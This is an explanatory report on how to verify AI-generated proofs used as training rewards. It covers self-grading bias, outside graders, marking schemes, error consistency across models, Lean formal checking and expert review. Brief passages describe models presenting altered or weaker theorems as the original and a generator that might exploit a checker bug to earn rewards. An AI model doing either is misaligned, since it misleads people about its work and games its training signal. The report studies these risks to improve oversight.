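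The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the mix of labels. Experts mostly saw difficult proofs, most of them wrong, and a verifier trained on these rejected 43% of correct proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair wrong proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged which repairs were correct. If both models miss the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

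The experts labelled about 2,000 proofs for the training, about as many as a training run like that of Qu and colleagues produces in two batches. Expert labels are therefore practical for training a verifier, though far too slow to be the reward. The held-out test covers new proofs, though not necessarily new problems, and measures general leniency. Kong and colleagues do not say whether the trained verifier still passes more of Intern's wrong proofs than other verifiers do. In NVIDIA's Olympiad system, related versions of one model made overlapping mistakes even after different training, so some extra leniency toward the model's own errors probably remains.

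### A grader from another family

Qu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter generator, QED-Nano, on grades from GPT-OSS-20B, a different developer's model, which rules out self-preference. They chose this grader for its accuracy and speed. The Qwen3 models they tested, which are relatives of the generator, could not reliably apply all the criteria in the marking schemes. GPT-OSS-20B graded almost as well as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and was faster.

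The grader also gets a marking scheme for each problem, written by a different model, Gemini 3 Pro. The scheme lists the intermediate results that earn points, the claims that earn nothing, and score caps for particular gaps. The design comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested how such information affects a grader. They collected 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems, and experts graded them from 0 to 7, giving an average of 2.38. The next table shows how many points above or below the experts each model graded on average.

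| Grader | Problem and proof only | With a marking scheme | With a marking scheme and a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme, DeepSeek-R1 gave about twice as many points as the experts did. Giving the models one removed most of the excess for every model, although GPT-4o still gave a full point too many. This is compatible with Gonzalez and colleagues' finding that a stricter marking scheme improved their judges only a little, because those judges already had a scheme.

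The best version, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, uses o3 with both documents and combines several runs. Its grades differ from the experts' by 0.926 points on average. Ma and colleagues' conference poster describes a further test in which each grader chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader's choices earned an average expert grade of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for choices based on the experts' own grades and 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail grader.

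A marking scheme written from a human solution can expose a shared blind spot, because it lists the steps a proof needs and the places where proofs of this problem usually fail. It helps less when a proof takes an unexpected route, and open problems have no reference solution from which to write one. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable, so some rewards are based on faulty schemes. Three of the graders in the table also wrote the proofs, but the figures are averages over all three writers, so they cannot show whether a grader favoured its own proofs.

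QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, more than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as its grader. This suggests that a verifier can train a generator to write better proofs than the verifier's own family does, at least when the verifier has a marking scheme. Part of the gain came from first training the generator on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Qu and colleagues kept the incorrect proofs because the generator may still learn something about proof writing from them.

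The outside grader also influences which problems the generator trains on. Qu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to grade the base model's attempts and dropped problems on which no attempt passed. If the grader wrongly passed 5% of failed attempts, a problem that the model never solves would show about six passes in 128 attempts and stay in the training set. Every reward for a pass on that problem would go to a wrong proof.

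After training, a developer can let one model both write and judge proofs again without corrupting any reward. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes how QED-Nano does this at test time. The model writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, then compares the results in pairs and keeps the better proof until one is left. This raises its score on IMO-ProofBench from 40.0% to 56.9% but uses about 22 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Because the gain combines the effects of merging and choosing, it does not measure how well the model judges its own work.

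### How independent other models are

Using another company's model as the verifier removes shared blind spots only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual and technical questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract that. If each is right on 90% of the questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. An established measure called error consistency compares the observed agreement with this figure:

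κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two models agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same, and by using the probabilities each model gives to the options.

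One study gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, each in multiple-choice and free-text form, and used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral lines then decided, without an answer key, whether each free-text answer was right. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

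Part of this correlation arises because strong judges resemble strong models. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, similarity still raised the scores, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the larger, better ones. The judge probably works out the answer itself and approves whatever matches, as Jin and colleagues found when models judged their own answers.

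Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If so, the outside models good enough to grade a strong generator are also the most likely to share its errors. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and none of the questions required a proof.

More recently, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol label the steps of 200 proofs. Claude models had written the proofs, and the proof checker Lean had helped produce the reference labels. Each of the four models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, all four would be expected to make a mistake on the same proof less than once in the 200 proofs, but they did so on 26.

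That number overstates the shared blind spots. A model counts as wrong if it misplaces an error by one step, and in one published example two of the four models rejected the proof but put the error a step late. Other cases depend on a convention, such as marking the last step of an unfinished argument as incorrect. Some labels may also be mistaken. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of steps labelled as errors, it judged 13 of 30 sound in each of the two largest groups of mathematical errors. Opus 5 is one of the four models, so its review cannot settle who was right. Three of the four come from one developer. But even if half of the 26 cases are artefacts, the remaining 13 are far more than chance would produce.

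A verifier can miss errors for reasons other than having been trained like the generator. Some proofs are hard for any reader to check, and the generator's reward is wrong whenever the verifier misses an error. In NVIDIA's Olympiad entry, three outside models from three developers overrated the same two proofs that the system's own verifier had overrated.

Goel and colleagues report one result in favour of using a different model. They trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 data sets, and found that the larger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more. The larger models learned by imitating answers rather than from rewards, but the result suggests that a supervisor has more to teach when its knowledge overlaps less with the student's.

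### Weighing independence against competence

An outside verifier that shares no blind spots with the generator may still pass more wrong proofs than the generator would, because it is worse at checking. Kong and colleagues' rates for current models allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting passed 26.7% of the wrong proofs in their full benchmark. Suppose it had also written the proofs, and that this multiplied its odds of passing a wrong one by some factor, the own-error odds ratio. The last column shows how large this ratio must be for the outside verifier to do equally well.

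| Outside verifier | Wrong proofs passed | Ratio at which it matches GPT-5.5 grading itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 4.5 |

Jin and colleagues found ratios between 2.3 and 8.5 for small models on medical images. At a ratio of 2.3, GPT-5.5 would pass about 46% of its own wrong proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 would then grade its proofs better than it does, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 would grade them worse. Nobody has published this ratio for GPT-5.5 or any other frontier model on proofs. The outside verifiers might also do worse on GPT-5.5's proofs than on the average proof in the benchmark, because stronger generators make subtler errors.

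On these figures, a developer who can find an outside verifier of nearly equal skill should use it, since even a small own-error effect makes the switch worthwhile. A developer whose model is far ahead of the others has a harder choice, but should first test whether its lead extends to checking proofs. Barkallah and colleagues cite Luong and colleagues' finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning to solve problems with known answers. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ability to find errors in proofs did not improve.

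Average rates also leave out how the errors are distributed. In the invented example from the theory section, a verifier always passes the same 70 of a generator's 700 wrong proofs, and after four checks 72 of the 316 accepted proofs are wrong, or 23%. A fifth check by the same verifier does not lower that share. If a weaker outside verifier makes the fifth check instead, passing 95% of the right proofs and half of the wrong ones of every kind, the share falls to 13%.

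The same outside verifier would be a poor replacement for the generator's own verifier. Used alone for a single check, it would leave 55% of the accepted proofs wrong, compared with 42% for the generator's own. It helps by catching some of the errors that the other verifier always misses, so it helps less when the two make the same mistakes. If it passes 80% of the remaining wrong proofs instead of half, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong falls only to 20%.

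There is some evidence that a weak but different verifier can help in practice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on Lean's labels, and one version correctly labelled every step in 8 of the 26 proofs described above. But it made errors on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four large models had labelled correctly. Part of its success comes from learning the benchmark's labelling conventions, so the test overstates how well it checks proofs.

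### Formal proof checkers

With Lean, no model has to judge the steps of a proof. Whoever wrote the proof, Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what has already been proved.

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that formal verification makes benchmarks such as that of Gonzalez and colleagues irrelevant. If a generator can write its proof in Lean, the kernel checks it automatically, and a judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. He adds that several judges, unlike the kernel, can all be confidently wrong at once. By his account, Gonzalez and colleagues mention Lean once and decline to use it because of the cost of annotation.

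Barkallah and colleagues point out that the libraries of formal mathematics lack much of what modern research uses, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with help from AI. Miranda replies in effect that only the statement needs to be formalised so carefully, because agents can find the formal proof themselves. That is plausible for many problems, and the approach gives a reliable reward to a generator that writes in Lean.

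Verifying a formal proof in Lean does not give a reward for a proof in ordinary language. The theorems in competition problems are already known to be true, and a Lean proof of one does not show whether a particular written argument is sound. To grade that argument, Lean would have to check a faithful translation of each step, and a model would have to write the translation. People also read proofs to understand why a theorem holds, and a formal proof may not make that clear.

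LeanPRM is a compromise that uses Lean only to produce training labels. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for some theorems, writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a step in Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it cannot repair its mistakes, and it is not asked to make mistakes deliberately. Lean then runs the formal steps in order. The sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model call reads the error message and sets aside failures that come only from Lean's syntax. This produces 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human labelling. A verifier trained on these proofs is given only the sentences.

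This addresses the weakness in the automatic labels of DeepSeekMath-V2, where an error that the verifier misses is labeled "correct". Lean flags a false step even if no model would have noticed it. If a generator in training wrote the paired proofs itself, the labels would cover its own most frequent errors, including those its verifier misses. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have not tried this. The errors in their data all come from Claude models, and they acknowledge that these may be too narrow a sample for a general verifier.

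The second call again relies on a model's judgement to decide whether a failure lies in the mathematics. Claude Opus 5 checked 47 proofs that this procedure had labelled wrong and found an error in only 27. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly slips in the formal language, but some labels remain doubtful.

Still, with the same training method and number of updates, Qwen3-4B improved more with Lean's labels than with PRM800K, a large set of human labels on solutions to mathematics problems. On human-graded Olympiad proofs, where guessing would score 50%, its score rose from 53.8% to 66.4% with Lean's labels and to 57.0% with the human labels. The human-labelled version did better on one of the five tests, which contains short solutions like those in its training data. The four large commercial models scored between 81% and 85% on the Olympiad proofs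 without special training, so exact labels did not make up for the small model's lack of skill.

A proof announced in November 2026 illustrates both Lean's strengths and its remaining gap. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and he published about 17 million lines of Lean in place of a paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of the argument. No human can check a text that long, and a language model grading it would face the same difficulty, with less reason to trust the result.

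The Lean community checked the proof in one day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, jointly certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and separate checkers then checked the proof. The reviewers also confirmed that the proof rests on no extra assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks.

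The statement was easy to settle because the Riemann hypothesis is famous and short, and other people had already formalised it. Few research problems come with such a reference. If the same model translates a problem into Lean and proves it, any misreading goes into the formal statement, and the kernel will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. *QED* reports similar changes in ordinary-language proofs, where models altered a quantifier, added an assumption or proved a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. Lean would accept any of these if the formal statement contained the same change.

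The checker could also contain an error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, and that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Such independence is hard to get from language models. Lean FRO's roadmap includes further safeguards for the kernel after one reported issue, and a command that lets users check a proof with a checker of their choice. A generator that earned rewards from a single kernel over a long training run might find a bug that ordinary users never meet, so a second checker would be worth the small overhead during training too.

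### Human experts

Human experts share no training with the generator, and they can judge both the argument and whether it answers the question. However, they don't always agree. Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their proofs to more than one expert, and the grades were within one point on the 0 to 7 scale in 87.5% of cases. The experts settled the other cases by discussion.

Experts' time is the main limit. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours on 1,360 proofs, or about 45 minutes each, including second opinions. That is three times what the first section assumed for grading a training batch by hand. *QED* limited its ablations to two problems because every extra variant of the system would have given volunteer mathematicians more proofs to read. Except in probability, it asked an expert to judge each problem at most once.

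Experts' time is therefore better spent checking the verifier than grading proofs in its place. The most informative proofs to check are those the verifier has accepted, because they include the errors it missed. If experts read 100 accepted proofs chosen at random and find every one correct, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is probably below 4%. At 45 minutes per proof, this takes 75 hours. A developer would have to repeat the check as training continues, because the generator's errors change and the original sample doesn't reflect the new ones.
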